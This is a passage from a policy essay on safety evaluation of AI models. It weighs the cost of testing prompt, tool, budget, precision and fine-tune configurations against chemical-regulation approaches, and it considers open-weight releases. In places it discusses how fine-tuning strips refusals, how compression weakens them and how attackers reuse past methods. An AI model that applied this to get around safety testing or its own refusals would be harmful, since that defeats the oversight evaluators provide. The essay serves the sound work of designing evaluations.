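The obvious remedy, testing every altered form, runs into multiplication. Suppose that an evaluator considers 5 prompts, 4 sets of tools, 6 computing budgets, 3 levels of precision and 10 fine-tuned versions, counting the original settings among the options. All these numbers are invented, and they are modest. The number of configurations is

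5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 3,600

Adding one option to each list gives 6 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 11 = 9,240, more than two and a half times as many.

AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, testing one configuration would cost $5,000, and testing all 3,600 would cost $18 million. A large developer could pay this for one model, and runs with lower token limits would cost less. Time is a bigger problem, because the tests would take about six months at 20 configurations a day.

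The evaluator could instead start from the default deployment and change one thing at a time. That takes only 24 tests: the default, plus 4 other prompts, 3 other tool sets, 5 other budgets, 2 other precisions and 9 other fine-tunes. These tests would miss any hazard that needs two changes together. For example, a model may be fairly harmless if it has only gained tools or only lost its refusals, but hazardous if both have happened. Allowing up to two changes at once brings the total to 221 tests, about 6% of all configurations.

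Software testers can run fewer tests by combining several changes in each one, so that every pair of options appears together in at least one test. Here this would take at least 60 tests, because there are 60 ways to pair a fine-tune with a token budget. But a third setting can hide a hazard that a pair creates. If a fine-tune and a tool set are dangerous together and the only test that combines them has a tiny budget, the model runs out of tokens before the evaluator sees the hazard.

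Random sampling works if hazardous configurations are common. If 36 of the 3,600 configurations are hazardous, 100 random tests have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one. If only one is hazardous, the chance is under 3%. But an attacker would start with whatever worked on the last model rather than sampling at random.

Evaluators can start there too, and some of the lists have an obvious extreme. A larger budget or a fuller set of tools seldom makes a model less able to do a task, and compression adds no knowledge. To test capability, an evaluator can therefore use the best tools, the largest budget and full precision, and try the 5 prompts on the 10 fine-tunes, which leaves 50 tests. This shortcut is less safe for testing refusals, because some compressed copies refuse much less than the originals. But if the fine-tuned copies have already stopped refusing, compression can't reduce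 refusals much further.

### Three answers and what they cost

The chemical rules include three approaches to choosing which form to test. The main UN rule is to test the form supplied, European law adds forms that people can reasonably be expected to use, and the British proposal for oxidisers was to test a more reactive form than anyone sells. The comparison below applies all three to the invented example, for a closed service in which users choose the prompt, tools and budget but can't change the weights.

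| Form to test | Configurations | Cost at $5,000 each | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form supplied | 1 | $5,000 | users alter the settings |
| Foreseeable forms | 120 | $600,000 | users find an alteration that nobody foresaw |
| The worst form | about 50 | $250,000, plus fine-tuning | testers miss the worst form, or overstate the product's hazard |

Testing a product in the form supplied is cheap, and the result applies to that product, which is enough for many purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound advice about drugs should test the chatbot its doctors will use. But the developer has to repeat the test whenever it changes the product, and the result can't show what the model is unable to do.

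Testing foreseeable forms is fairer to the developer than testing the worst form, since it leaves out alterations that hardly anyone could make. But it is hard to agree on what is foreseeable. Chemical companies have long experience of what customers do with aluminium powder, whereas the list of foreseeable alterations to an AI model changes within months, and the developer has an interest in keeping it short.

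In this example, testing the worst form takes fewer tests than testing the foreseeable forms, because the evaluator skips the weaker settings. This works only if the evaluator is right about which settings are weaker. The work is also harder, because somebody has to do the fine-tuning well. The developer then has to guard the fine-tuned model, since anyone who stole it would not need to do that work themselves.

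Testing the worst form can also raise false alarms. A closed model might be able to help with a dangerous task only after fine-tuning that no customer can carry out. Keeping it off the market for that reason would be like banning iron girders because iron powder can ignite. For a closed service, I would use the worst-form result mainly to decide how strong the safeguards and weight protection need to be, then test the supplied form to see whether the safeguards work.

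### Open weights

This division of labour stops working when the developer publishes the weights. Users can then change the precision and fine-tune the model as well, so they can use all 3,600 configurations instead of 120. They can also create fine-tunes beyond the 10 on the evaluator's list.

The second and third answers also become more similar. People have removed the refusals from earlier open-weight models and connected the models to tools, so any developer can foresee that people will do the same to the next one. Under the European standard for chemicals, a copy without refusals would count as a form in which people can reasonably be expected to use the model. A test of foreseeable forms therefore has to include something close to the worst form that a plausible attacker could produce on their budget.

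Mistakes are also harder to correct in open-weight models. When SecureBio found a weakness in one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could change the model before release. A developer can still change a closed model after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Better tools and fine-tuning methods will keep appearing, and people can apply them to those copies. A safety margin that is adequate at release may not be adequate a year later, so open-weight models need a larger one.

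The extra hazard from an open release depends on how strong the open models are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures come from general benchmark scores, and the gap may be larger for particular dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for computer security.

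With a gap this short, tests of closed models without their safeguards are useful not only to the company that runs them. A developer might find in January that its new model could help with a serious attack once its refusals are removed. Filters may keep that ability from the developer's own customers, but by April, or perhaps July for hacking, anyone may be able to download and alter a model of similar strength. If the developer publishes the January result, it is the best early warning that governments and other developers have.

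The gap also limits how long an evaluator can take. Testing all 3,600 configurations of a closed model at 20 a day would take six months, and an open-weight model might match the closed model three months before the testing finished.
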